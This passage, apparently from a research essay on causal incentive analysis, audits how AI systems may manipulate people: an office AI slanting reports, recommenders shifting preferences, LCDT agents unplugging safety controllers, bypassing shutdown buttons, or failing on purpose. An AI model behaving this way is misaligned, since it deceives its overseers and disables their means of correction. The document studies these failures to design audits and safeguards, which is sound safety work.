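Suppose a company builds the office AI this way. An honest report earns 3 on average, and a slanted one earns 7. The critic learns these two values, and the actor sends slanted reports because the critic's estimate for them is higher.

In 2019, Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because of an apparently reasonable way to draw such a system. In that diagram, the critic's estimates are the only decision, and the actor's choice is an ordinary node. The state and the reward depend on the actor's choice but not on the critic's estimates. No path from the critic's decision to its payoff passes through the state or the reward, so the test shows no incentive to influence them. In the manager example, her approval is part of the state, so an auditor would conclude that the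 AI has no reason to manipulate her, even though it slants every report.

The critic affects the actor by changing the rule that the actor learns. The diagram leaves out this dependence, which is between mechanism variables. If the manager began to prefer honest reports, the critic's estimates would change first and the actor's rule would follow, but if someone had frozen the critic, the actor would keep slanting its reports.

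The causal test from the previous section identifies both components as agents, so the corrected diagram has two decisions, the estimates and the action, each with its own payoff. But correcting the labels isn't enough to get the right answer. Running the path test on each component separately would still show no incentive to influence the state or the reward. The actor's payoff is the critic's estimate, which doesn't depend on what the manager does this time. The critic gets the same payoff for correctly estimating a low reward as a high one.

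The path test doesn't apply to the corrected diagram, since Everitt and colleagues proved it only for a single agent with a single decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) identifies an extension to several agents as an important next step. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to use the existing test in the meantime. An analyst can hold every policy but one fixed, or treat a set of decisions as one. The first is often unrealistic because the other policies would adapt, as the actor's does. The second works only when there is really a single agent.

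*Discovering Agents* gives a third diagram, which leaves out the critic and the internal payoffs. One agent chooses an action, the action affects the state, and the state affects the reward, which is now the agent's payoff. The state is on the path from the action to the reward, and the reward is at the end of that path, so by the test the agent has an incentive to control both.

| Diagram | Decisions | Payoffs | Incentive to influence state and reward |
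| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor drawn as a non-agent | Critic's estimates | Critic's accuracy | None found |
| Corrected, two agents | Estimates and action | Critic's accuracy, estimate for the chosen action | Path test doesn't apply |
| Coarser, one agent | Action | Reward | Found for both |

The coarser diagram leaves out detail but gives the most useful answer. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof for the one-step case is a good reason to accept that answer there.

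Such agreement between levels of detail is not guaranteed. In the comments on the *Discovering Agents* post, Zachary Kenton said he expected some agency to remain when the level of detail changes, but not the same number of agents or the same decision variables. He had no results on this yet. An auditor who finds two agents should therefore try a coarser diagram and check it against behaviour. If the coarse diagram of the office is right, the AI will switch to honest reports once the manager starts to reward them and the AI has had time to learn. An auditor could test that in simulation.

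### A recommender paid for predicted clicks

The second case is Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which has an incentive to change users' opinions because those opinions affect clicks. As a fix, the researchers proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks.

In the new diagram, the payoff depends on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, which the diagram shows as ordinary chance nodes, but no arrow runs from the changed opinions to the payoff. By the path test, the system therefore has no incentive to influence them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it should keep choosing posts that suit the user.

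*Discovering Agents* objects that this conclusion depends on how the company obtained the user model, which the diagram doesn't show. Companies commonly train such models on records of past clicks. If recommendations had already changed the people in those records, the model's predictions reflect that change too.

In an invented example, everyone clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5. New users click on an angry post with probability 0.4, but after a few weeks of seeing angry posts, that rises to 0.7. If 80% of the recorded views of angry posts come from users who have already changed, the model predicts a click rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. The recommender then shows angry posts to a new user who prefers calm ones, and this may change the user as it changed the others.

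If angry posts had no lasting effect on people, the recorded rate would be 0.4 and the recommender would choose calm posts. So the recommender's policy depends on how people's opinions respond to its posts. *Discovering Agents* counts this as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

While the model that predicts clicks is frozen, the recommender gains nothing by changing this user's opinions, because her predicted clicks don't change when her opinions do. She still sees the same angry posts. If the company retrains the model on each month's clicks, a graph covering several months has an ordinary path from posts through opinions and click records to later payoffs. A recommender that optimises over those months then has a control incentive in the standard sense.

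Labelling the user's opinions as an agent's decision would not solve this. LCDT would cut the arrow from the posts to the changed opinions, but in the diagram the payoff doesn't depend on those opinions, so the predictions would still be 0.64 and 0.5, and the recommender would still choose the angry post.

Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They said the model must predict what the original user would click, excluding changes caused by earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict how each post would do if offered on its own. In the example, a model trained only on new users would predict 0.4 for angry posts, and the recommender would choose calm ones. Offering posts one at a time to long-standing users wouldn't be enough, because those users have already changed.

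*Discovering Agents* accepts that Everitt and colleagues probably had a safer model in mind, but objects that the same diagram also fits an unsafe one. It concludes that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no arrows enter the mechanism of any non-decision node, meaning that the rule behind each such node stays the same when the rules behind other nodes change. The click model trained on past records breaks this condition because its predictions depend on how people react to posts.

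The condition also catches some missed agents. A diagram might show the manager as an ordinary node that approves slanted reports with probability 0.8. If she learns that the AI always slants its reports, she might start approving only 30% of them, and slanting would then earn 2 on average instead of 7. She would have changed her rule in response to the AI's, so the diagram and its numbers would be unreliable until someone redraws her as an agent.

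### Preferences that drift without an incentive

*Discovering Agents* lists path-specific objectives among the methods that rely on this kind of analysis. Farquhar and colleagues tested those objectives on a simulated recommender, where they could set users' preferences directly instead of learning them from click records. This avoids the problem with the user model. The simulation came from an earlier paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020).

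The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and it runs in 20 parallel environments. At each step, the program samples users according to their loyalty to the service, and a small neural network picks an article for each one. A click earns the network 1 point and makes that type of user more loyal, so the program samples it more often. Seeing an article also makes the user more interested in articles of that type, whether or not the user clicks. Each run lasts 2,000 steps.

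The networks learn in two ways. Ordinary training improves their predictions of what users will click. Every ten steps, the program also copies the highest-scoring networks over the lowest-scoring ones. A network that has made its users' tastes more predictable tends to score higher and get copied, so the copying gives networks an incentive to shape their users.

To remove this incentive to influence preferences (the delicate state), Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decided which networks to copy. In the new score, they tried three substitutes for the preferences the network had produced.

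| Version | Preferences used in the score |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed state | The users' preferences at the start |
| Policy baseline | Those the users would have developed under random recommendations |
| State baseline | A simple forecast in which each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |

All three methods reduced preference drift by similar amounts. The policy baseline, which is closest to the theory, did slightly better. Each version added less than 15% to training time. The paper plots the results over 100 runs but doesn't state the amount of drift in the text, so the results are better evidence for how the methods rank than for how much each one helps.

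An older method, context-swapping, moves networks between environments so that they benefit less from the users they have shaped. It slowed learning, so users' preferences drifted less at first. Later it made the networks more accurate, and the preferences ended up drifting more.

Removing the incentive removed only part of the drift, because accuracy itself causes drift in the simulation. An accurate recommender keeps showing each type of user the same topic, and the user's interest in that topic keeps growing.

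Farquhar and colleagues' method is safe only where the delicate state is stable. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling and even rough use. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. The simulated preferences are not stable, since every recommendation pushes them the same way.

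One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a state is unstable, but showing that a state is stable is much harder, because no set of trials covers everything a system might do. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the useful action is sometimes the harmful one. If the article that interests a user most also radicalises them, a recommender with no incentive to change anyone's beliefs will still radicalise people. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the broader term "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence something either as a means or as a side effect. An auditor who checks only for control incentives will miss the side effects.

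Even a stable state leaves some risk from accidents. In the ice cream example, Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time. It averaged 1.43 points instead of 1, because it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then used the short path. With an 11-point penalty for pushing, its average was 0.9. The difference between the two averages implies that the agent pushed the person in about 5% of runs.

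The protection can also fail if the designer fills in the delicate state with substitute preferences that depend on anything the AI's action affects, because the incentive then returns. Farquhar and colleagues treat the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks as a special case of their method, with preferences fixed at their starting values. Training the recommender's user model on data that reflects the AI's own past effects can undermine this.

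An inaccurate substitute still removes the incentive if it is independent of the AI's action, so the inaccuracy is less serious, though it may lead to worse plans. Some inaccuracy is hard to avoid because experiments alone can't determine the correct path-specific value for effects over more than one step. For these, designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

Finally, the designer may fail to mark something delicate. Loyalty was left unmarked, and none of the methods appreciably changed how it drifted. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. But if the variable had stood for compulsive use, the methods would not have protected users from it.

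### Telling label errors from arrow errors

The actor-critic diagram shows how one round works, but it has a label error because it doesn't label one of the decision-makers or its payoff. The recommender diagram can have an arrow error, because it doesn't show that predicted clicks depend on how people react to posts. The missing arrow runs between mechanism variables, so someone who checks only the visible arrows won't find it.

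An analyst can tell a wrong label from a missing arrow by correcting one at a time and checking whether the conclusion changes. Relabelling the actor shows that the path test doesn't apply. Relabelling the recommender's user doesn't change the conclusion, but adding the missing arrow shows that the recommender's policy responds to its influence on people.

An arrow can also be wrong because someone confused a decision with the rule for making it. *Discovering Agents* discusses a 2021 paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt about agents whose actions a human can override. Their diagram showed the agent's decision rule as an ordinary decision, with an arrow into it from the override. A reader could take this to mean that, before acting, the agent sees whether the human will override it. In the redrawn version, the agent doesn't see this, but its decision rule can still adapt to how overrides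 work.

The method in *MONA* trains an AI on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The argument that this gives the AI no incentive to control later states holds only if the causal diagram is right to have no arrow from the observed results of the AI's action to the overseer's judgement. When the judgement did depend on those results, the researchers found that multi-step reward hacking could return. They also acknowledge that an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of the current step remains, even when the diagram includes every arrow.

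These cases suggest the following order for an audit.

1. For each ordinary node, find out what set the rule behind it and whether that rule would change if people or other components behaved differently. For a learned model, this means checking whose behaviour produced the training data.
2. List every component that learns, with the signal it learns from. A component with its own signal may need its own decision and payoff.
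3. Count the decisions. If there is more than one, find a coarser diagram that predicts the same behaviour, or don't use the single-decision path test.
4. Make any cuts that the influence-severing rule requires, then look for paths from the decision to the payoff through the people or objects that need protection.
5. Test a finding of no incentive by changing how people respond. For the recommender, simulate users who start with the same preferences but never change them, collect new click records and retrain everything. If the recommendations change, the original system was responding to its influence on people.
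6. Measure side effects separately, by comparing the system with both a random policy and an accurate one that has no incentive to influence the protected state.

A recheck starts with the diagram's arrows and then moves to its labels, because the causal test for agents needs a correct account of which variables respond to which. In the comments on the *Discovering Agents* post, Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, doubted that such an account could be given for physical systems. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and thought the paper did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it. Everitt agreed that the method depends on first dividing the variables into ordinary and mechanism ones, and said that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution. Replying to a separate question about how much computation the method needs, he said that the work's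 main value was conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". An auditor with a real system will have to answer some questions like Carey's by judgement, and should record those answers alongside the diagram.

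## Working out what it costs to label too many nodes

When no test settles whether something is an agent, labeling it as one is the obvious precaution, but each false positive can take away some of the AI's abilities, and some false positives make it dangerous. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* leans toward this precaution, suggesting that the AI be taught to copy people's habit of seeing agents where there are none. The payoffs in the examples below are illustrative.

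### A thermostat labelled as an agent

An AI manages a meeting room and gets 10 points if the room is warm when people arrive. It loses 1 point for turning up the thermostat, which raises the chance of a warm room from 0.2 to 0.9. If the AI's causal model labels the thermostat as a device, the expected score is 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8 for turning it up and 10 × 0.2 = 2 for leaving it alone, so the AI turns it up.

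Thermostats are easy to mislabel, as the tests of agency showed. If this one is labelled an agent, LCDT cuts the arrow from the dial to the thermostat's switching. The AI still predicts that the dial will move, but it expects the heating to come on equally often whatever the dial reads. With a prior of one half on each action, it puts the chance of a warm room at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. It therefore calculates an expected score of 4.5 for turning the dial and 5.5 for leaving it. The AI leaves the dial alone and scores 2 points on average, 6 fewer than if it had turned the dial.

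Making the warm room more valuable doesn't change the AI's choice. If it were worth 1,000 points, the AI would still save the 1 point of effort and forgo 699 points.

The prior doesn't affect this choice, but it can matter once there is another way to heat the room. An AI that uses a portable heater loses 4 points but warms the room with probability 0.9 whatever the thermostat does, so its expected score is 5. An AI with the even prior expects 5.5 from doing nothing and leaves the heater off. If its prior gives turning the dial a probability of only 0.1, it expects 2.7 from doing nothing and switches the heater on. It then loses 3 points compared with using the thermostat, instead of the 6 it would lose by doing nothing.

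A false positive shows up as a bad forecast. The AI that labeled the thermostat an agent expected 5.5 and got 2, whereas an AI that misses an agent predicts accurately. But correct labels also produce bad forecasts, so a bad forecast shows only that LCDT has cut something that matters. A designer can still measure the loss, because the AI's full causal model is available outside the moment of decision. Without the cut, the best plan scores 8 and the plan the AI chose scores 2. For the manager in the office example, the scores are 7 and 3. A designer can't tell from these scores that the thermostat's label is a mistake and the manager's is correct.

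The risk of losing a route also grows with its length, since one label is enough to close it. If an action must pass through five devices and each has an independent 10% chance of a wrong label, the route stays open with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A wrong label on a shared device is worse. If everything the AI does passes through one mail server, a wrong label on that server can make all of the AI's work look pointless.

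### The price of correct labels

An AI using LCDT would lose some points even if every label were right. Suppose we replace the thermostat with a colleague who can unlock a door, and keep the numbers the same. The AI won't ask her to open it, so it loses the same 6 points. This loss comes with some protection, unlike the loss from labeling the thermostat an agent, because an AI that expects to gain nothing by asking her also expects to gain nothing by deceiving her.

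Losing human feedback matters more than losing requests. The approval test showed that an LCDT agent is indifferent between right and wrong answers when a person judges them, so it gives the wrong answer if the right one takes slightly more work. Koen Holtman pointed out that, for the same reason, the agent ignores a reward that a person supplies but may do very well with one from a sensor or a program.

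Holtman's contrast assumes that the causal model treats the sensor and its software as non-agents. If the model wrongly labels the sensor an agent, the good case becomes the bad one, because the AI expects the same reading whatever it does and all the learning that depended on the sensor is wasted. This mistake is most likely when the "sensor" is a neural network trained to predict people's ratings, since the causal test classifies a frozen network differently depending on whether the graph includes its training.

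Correct labels also remove an agent's reasons to warn people. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a person vigilant if she orders a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would do more harm than stopping it. Their definition of a controllable AI requires the AI to make sure that she is vigilant, which rules out deceiving her or withholding what she needs to know. An LCDT agent has no reason either to deceive her about a fault or to tell her about it, so it stays silent if a warning would lower its expected utility at all.

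Shimi and Hubinger looked for a less restrictive version of LCDT. One variant, LCDT[1], lets the AI act through one other decision and makes the cut after that. An AI using it could ask for the door to be opened, but the variant also brings back the behaviour that LCDT was meant to prevent. They show this with a game of *n* rounds in which the AI scores 1 for matching a person's choice in each round but the last, and 2*n* for matching in the last. The person copies the AI in the last round only if the AI has failed every earlier one. Playing honestly earns *n* − 1 + *n* = 2*n* − 1 on average, because the AI has an even chance of matching in the last round. Failing on purpose earns 2*n*. With five rounds, that is 9 against 10. An AI using LCDT plays honestly, while one using LCDT[1] fails on purpose.

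A stricter variant cuts the links between all agents in the graph, as if none could influence another. That ruins the main use Shimi and Hubinger had in mind, imitating HCH, because people in HCH work by consulting each other. Cutting any link between two parties that affect each other makes the forecast worse, and this variant cuts many such links that have nothing to do with the AI's own influence.

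### A safety controller the AI unplugs

So far the wrong label has only made the AI less useful. It can also make the AI destructive when the mislabelled object prevents harm.

A factory AI runs a machine that overheats on 5% of days. An automatic controller always shuts it down in time. Without the controller, overheating does 1,000 points of damage. The AI can save 1 point of running costs by unplugging the controller or by removing the cable that carries its shutdown signal. In the last column, the causal model labels the controller's signal as an agent's decision, and the prior assigns a probability of one half each to leaving the controller alone and unplugging it.

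| Action | True average score | Score with the controller labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the controller alone | 0 | −25 |
| Unplug it | −49 | −24 |
| Remove its signal cable | −49 | −49 |

The AI unplugs the controller. It predicts that the controller will send its signal half the time whether or not it has power, so unplugging always looks better by exactly the one point it saves. A different prior or a larger explosion would change the expected scores of both options equally.

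The AI's utility counts the damage in full, so this isn't a failure to value safety. The AI refuses to remove the cable because the cable comes after the labelled decision, where LCDT leaves the AI's influence intact, whereas the power supply comes before that decision. A designer who tested the AI only by giving it a reason to remove the cable would conclude that it took good care of the equipment.

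*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) helps explain why the size of the damage makes no difference. It describes an agent that believes a coin can only land tails, and so would bet against heads "at any odds". An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads bets the same way, because its actions can't change its reward in that case. If the factory AI's prior gives unplugging a probability of zero, the AI likewise treats a dead controller as impossible and will risk any amount of damage on that assumption.

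Designers can use such disbelief deliberately. In the paper's main example, a robot hands out wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. By default, it gives everybody a wristband. People recheck only 1% of the guests, but a robot built to act as if they recheck everyone gives wristbands only to guests it believes are old enough. The designers chose what that robot would disbelieve, and the robot had no control over whether a recheck happened. The factory AI, however, does control the plug. LCDT makes it plan as though it could not influence how the controller responds to the plug, and a person who mislabels the controller did not choose this disbelief.

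### Indifference to a shutdown button

The factory AI resembles a case that safety researchers had studied before LCDT. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ask what payoff an AI should get for shutting down when someone presses its button. Suppose it can get 10 by working. If shutting down is worth 4, the AI gains by keeping people from pressing the button, and if shutting down is worth 16, it gains by making them press it. At exactly 10 it has neither incentive, so it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Holtman identified the indifference that LCDT produces as the same kind.

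Soares and colleagues want more than indifference. They also want an AI to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and to preserve people's ability to shut it down. An indifferent AI has no reason to do either.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a slight benefit can be enough to make an AI bypass its shutdown button. He models an AI that learns what a person values and may have an error in its reward function. Its reward for shutting down equals what it would expect to earn by carrying on from the point where the button works. If bypassing the button would reduce its reward even trivially, the AI leaves the button alone, and the person can shut down a faulty system. But if the AI finds another use for the button's parts, worth "a slight benefit", it bypasses the button. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, so the person can expect to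 lose overall whatever orders she gives.

How much of this applies to LCDT depends on which nodes are labeled as agents. Carey and Everitt compare two kinds of indifference. Under the older kind, the AI need not preserve equipment that it uses only for shutting down. Under causal indifference, it plans as if the person's instruction were set by an outside intervention, so it has a reason to prepare for any instruction she might give.

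LCDT does much the same when the operator is labeled as an agent and the equipment isn't. Suppose she orders a stop with probability 0.1, failing to stop loses 20 points, and taking the brake apart for its motor gains 1. In its model, the AI can't change the probability of the order, so dismantling the brake scores 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, and it keeps the brake. If someone labels the brake as an agent too, as a precaution, the AI expects the brake to respond just as well without a motor, so dismantling it scores 1.

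### Small gains and unlimited side effects

The factory AI illustrates Joe Collman's general objection that an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm through other agents for a tiny gain on some other path.

His own example, an AI that deletes itself to free up disk space, can happen without any mistaken label. LCDT treats the AI's later decisions as beyond its influence, so the AI assumes that its future self will produce the same output after the deletion. If that future work is worth 100 points and the free space is worth 0.01, deleting itself scores 0.01 higher than not doing so. Labeling extra nodes as agents increases the number of things that an AI will sacrifice in this way.

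Evan Hubinger called this behaviour "totally fine", because it would show up in training, where developers could correct it. Collman still couldn't see how anyone would find a model that decides this way and consistently does the right thing in training.

Hubinger's reply works well for self-deletion, since developers can restore a backup. It works less well for the safety controller, where the first example of the harm may be a real explosion unless training takes place in a simulator. The reply also requires the opportunity to come up during training. If a chance to unplug something useful arises in one situation out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 training situations will contain no example about 90% of the time.

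When developers do catch the behaviour, it should be easier to correct than manipulation. Soares and colleagues distrust penalties for deception because an AI that still gains by deceiving people will search for a method that the penalty doesn't cover. The factory AI, by contrast, unplugs the controller only to gain 1 point, so a penalty of 2 for unplugging it is enough, since that penalty affects the AI's score without passing through any agent. Removing the false label also works, and gives the AI a reason to keep the controller in repair. But developers must make one of these corrections for every object that the AI might damage for a small saving.

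Path-specific objectives have a milder version of this problem. In the ice cream example from Farquhar and colleagues, the agent's plan assumes the person stays on the path even after a push, so pushing doesn't make the short path look useful. But the plan doesn't count the push as harmful either. By the example's payoffs, pushing the person and then going the long way scores 1 in the plan, the same as just going the long way, so a bonus of 0.1 for the push would lead the agent to push.

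### The burned kite

The pushed person who is still standing on the path raises the question that Collman and the others argued over longest. Collman's example was a burned kite. The AI can remark on the weather or burn the kite, and the person flying it can steer left, steer right or gesture angrily. If the AI burns the kite, she can no longer steer it. LCDT doesn't let the AI predict that its action will affect her decision, so what should it expect her to do?

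Adam Shimi answered that the AI averages over her possible sets of options the same way it averages over her choices. In effect, it assumes that she already has some expectation of what it will do and that nothing can change that expectation. So with the earlier prior of 0.1 on burning, it always assigns a 0.9 probability to her having a kite to steer.

Collman thought that options were different from choices. An AI can predict that a kite flyer will ignore its action when choosing just by assuming something odd about how she thinks, but it has to contradict itself to predict that she will steer a kite that no longer exists. He also thought this problem was everywhere, because any action with real consequences changes what somebody can do later. So either the AI believes that its actions do nothing, or it can end up 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that someone is flying it.

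Hubinger accepted the second, since the contradiction appears only when the AI makes a decision and wouldn't stop the AI from imitating HCH. Holtman didn't think "contradiction" was the right word, because the cut model doesn't crash. It projects a future in which the person mimes, perhaps holding a string with no kite on the end. He did worry about the quality of the scores, since a model forced into situations unlike its training data can produce garbage that is possibly dangerous.

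Another commenter suspected that an agent clever enough to build a causal model would notice the missing links and put them back. Hubinger replied that the agent knows the links exist but doesn't care, because under LCDT it never expects to gain anything by changing how it decides. Shimi added that the agent decides using only the cut graph, which doesn't contain the information needed to detect the cut.

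These replies deal with crashing and self-repair, but not with Collman's later and better point that the AI's choice can depend on how someone happened to draw the graph. Suppose the kite carries a camera whose pictures are worth 10 points, and burning the kite clears the way for a delivery drone, worth 1 point. She always steers the kite if she has one.

- If the graph shows the pictures as a result of her steering alone, leaving the kite scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and burning it scores 10. The AI burns it.
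- If the graph shows that the pictures need both her steering and an intact kite, leaving it scores 9 and burning it scores 1. The AI leaves it alone.

Without the cut, the two graphs lead to the same action, because she can steer only if there is a kite, but with the cut they lead to opposite actions. Collman found the same thing in the self-deletion example. Deletion looks useful if the graph has an arrow straight from deletion to free memory, but it appears to free nothing if the arrow runs through the memory that the AI's future self takes up and that memory counts as part of the future self.

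To repair this, he suggested placing a node for the person's predicted options immediately after the AI's action, labelling it as an agent and working out everything else from it. The AI then believes consistently that the kite survives, and so that its attempt to burn the kite fails. This removes the contradiction, but the AI also ends up believing that most of its actions achieve very little, and Collman didn't think the repair would help with side effects.

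Whether the incoherence matters therefore depends on the AI's task. An imitator is rewarded for matching an output, and Shimi argued that this doesn't require it to change anybody's options, though Collman answered that its actions would change them slightly anyway. An AI that acts in a factory or an office constantly changes people's options. Its designers would have to check each graph for places where the payoff depends on both a labelled node and the conditions that make that node's behaviour possible.

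### Simulated people with agent labels

Imitating HCH was supposed to be the safe case, so it matters whether labeling too many nodes as agents causes trouble there too. An AI that imitates HCH may end up running something like HCH's simulated people inside its own computation. If these simulations count as agents, LCDT cuts the links to them.

The AI can still match its output to HCH's, because that path to its score doesn't run through the simulated people. Collman's objection was about maintaining the simulation. When an adjustment affects the result both through simulated people and through other paths, the AI counts only the effects through the other paths.

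Suppose the AI gets 10 points for matching HCH's answer. It could compress one of the simulated people, which saves 1 point of computing time but lowers the chance of a match from 0.9 to 0.5. Without an agent label on that person, keeping the full version scores 9 and compressing it scores 6. With the label and an even prior, the AI puts the chance of a match at 0.7 either way, so keeping the full version scores 7 and compressing it scores 8. The AI therefore compresses the person, which makes the imitation worse. It also wouldn't spend 1 point on repairing a faulty simulated person, for the same reason it wouldn't turn up the thermostat.

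Removing the label doesn't fully solve the problem, because it restores the incentive to make the simulated people more predictable. Shimi noticed that the AI will improve its model of an agent only if the task measures the model's quality through something other than the agent's own actions.

Hubinger replied that the problem arises only if the AI runs agents internally, and that LCDT would push it towards non-agentic means instead. He added that dividing a decision into smaller computations is a problem for every theory based on causal decision theory.

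Collman doubted that non-agentic means existed. If a simulation responds to every input as a person would, then by its behaviour it is as much an agent as she is, and a test that labels it a non-agent must be too narrow. He considered one possible exception, that the AI might need to reproduce only some of a person's responses, and that this smaller set might not amount to an agent. That could be true for a narrow task, but it is less plausible for HCH, whose value is supposed to come from people using their full judgement on hard questions.

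Collman also worried that the AI might create an agent as a side effect of an adjustment. To avoid that reliably, the AI would have to care whether its actions bring agents into existence, and he thought this was fundamentally incompatible with complete indifference to influencing them. He sketched a numbered hierarchy of LCDT agents that would let an AI safely create certain kinds of agent. Each would keep its links to agents with higher numbers and cut the rest, but he expected that the scheme probably wouldn't work.

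In a later exchange with Hubinger, Collman still believed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but he also still expected it to be too broken to do anything useful. By then Hubinger was making a more modest case for LCDT, presenting it as a demonstration that specifying this kind of myopia is no harder than specifying agency. That still leaves a lot to specify. As the thermostat and controller examples show, a definition that counts too many things as agents can leave a room cold or a machine without its safety cut-off.

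## Choosing labels and safeguards when the tests are uncertain

Tests of agency often give only a probability. A designer might estimate a 5% chance that a person is behind a scheduling tool, and still have to decide whether to label the tool an agent. That decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.

### A threshold for labelling

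Let *p* be the probability that a node is an agent, C_extra the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a false negative. A label is a mistake only if the node is not an agent, so adding one has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_extra. Leaving it off has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The label is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_extra / (C_extra + C_miss)

Wrongly labelling the meeting-room thermostat as an agent lost 6 points. If failing to label a person as an agent loses 100, the threshold for applying the label is a probability of 6/106, or about 0.057. The scheduling tool has a 5% probability of being an agent, just below the threshold, so it stays unlabelled. *The Agential View of Misfortune* compares errors in the same way for a lung cancer test, where overlooking a tumour is generally worse than a false alarm.

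Labeling a person correctly also does some harm, because the AI stops asking her for help. C_miss should therefore be the harm from missing her minus the harm from losing her help. If manipulating her does 106 points of harm and losing her help does 6, C_miss is 100.

The threshold also determines how strong the test evidence must be before a node loses its agent label. Suppose a test recognises 90% of agents and correctly clears 90% of non-agents. If a node starts at even odds and the test clears it, there is still a 10% chance that it is an agent, so it should keep its label. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also clears it, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the second test always gives the same answer as the first, the chance stays at 10%. A second test therefore adds little if it shares the first one's blind spot, such as the one for the clerk who wants to go on the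 supplier's trip.

The losses from mislabelling differ a great deal between nodes. The factory AI that unplugged its mislabelled safety controller lost 49 points a day on average. Using 49 as C_extra raises the threshold to 49/149, or 0.33. If an explosion did 10,000 points of damage instead of 1,000, the average loss would be 499 and the threshold 0.83. Labelling every doubtful node "to be safe" would include a controller that is almost certainly just a machine, and the AI would then have a reason to unplug it. It is better to lower C_extra first, for instance by penalising the AI for touching the controller's power supply, and then decide about the label.

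The formula treats each node separately, which isn't always right. In the earlier example with a careful manager and a credulous one, labelling only the careful manager made the AI start slanting its reports. A designer should therefore recalculate the AI's plan after each change to the labels.

### Many small risks and a planner that finds them

Suppose an organisation has 100 agents and the labelling process misses each one independently with probability 0.01. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Bringing that chance below 5% would require a miss probability of about 0.0005 per agent.

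Following the threshold doesn't prevent this. Twenty nodes that each have a 5% chance of being an agent would all stay unlabelled, and the chance that at least one of them is an agent is 64%. Leaving all 20 unlabelled still has a lower expected loss (20 × 0.05 × 100 = 100) than labelling them all (20 × 0.95 × 6 = 114). But an organisation can't claim that "this AI has no reason to manipulate anyone here" when there is a 64% chance that the claim is wrong.

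Misses may also have a common cause. If all 100 agents are clerks behind copies of the same tool, the process may miss either all of them or none. The chance of any miss is then only 1%, but a miss would leave all 100 clerks exposed.

Trying to label several agents along the same route makes that route less likely to stay open. If every route to the payoff passes through two agents, and the labeling process misses each independently with probability 0.01, a given route stays open with probability 0.0001. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one is open is about 1%.

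An accuracy figure also counts all nodes equally, so it can understate how often an AI will influence a mislabelled person. Suppose 99 of 100 people are correctly labelled as agents. An AI that chose someone to influence at random would pick the mislabelled person 1% of the time. For an LCDT agent, influence over the other 99 adds nothing to its score. If influencing the remaining person would raise its score on balance, the agent does so every time, and if it has ten messages to write, it may aim all ten at her.

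The search also picks out the worst misses. Suppose the value of influencing a person is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 points. One missed person is then worth 5 points on average. With nine missed people, the most valuable one to influence is worth 9 on average, and the AI's best plan will involve influencing that person. An estimate of C_miss based on a typical employee will therefore be too low.

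A designer can use the same search before deployment by running the planner in simulation, listing the unlabelled nodes that its best plans pass through, and investigating those nodes first. After correcting the labels, the designer can run the planner again. This focuses the effort on the nodes where a missing label would benefit the AI most, though it finds only routes that the causal model contains.

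### Copying people's readiness to see agents

The suggestion in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that the AI copy people's labels relies on people erring on the cautious side.

*Religion and Morality* uses error management theory to set out a well-known argument for why people would see too many agents. The theory holds that natural selection favours minds that avoid the more harmful mistake. Mistaking a rustling tree for a predator wastes a little effort, while the opposite mistake can be fatal. The threshold formula applies here, with harm measured by its effect on survival. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed predator does 1,000, the threshold is about 0.001.

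Even if that account is right, it is a poor reason to copy the habit into an AI. The habit was shaped by consequences that have nothing to do with safety controllers, for which the threshold was 0.33 or more. An AI that copies people's labels also copies their threshold, which nobody chose for the AI's task.

The experimental evidence for over-detection is mixed. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* cites Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's animation of moving shapes, which people readily described in terms of intentions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites an experiment in which participants reported seeing letters or faces in images of pure noise over a third of the time. But the researchers had suggested to them that letters or faces might be present, so the result may reflect expectation more than a general readiness to see agents.

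In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) separated the two. They showed 74 people short animations of moving dots. In half of the animations, 12 of the dots marked the body of someone walking, and in the other half the same dots were scrambled. The researchers added between 24 and 192 dots as visual noise. They told one group that 75% of the animations contained a walker and the other that 25% did. Each person judged 160 animations.

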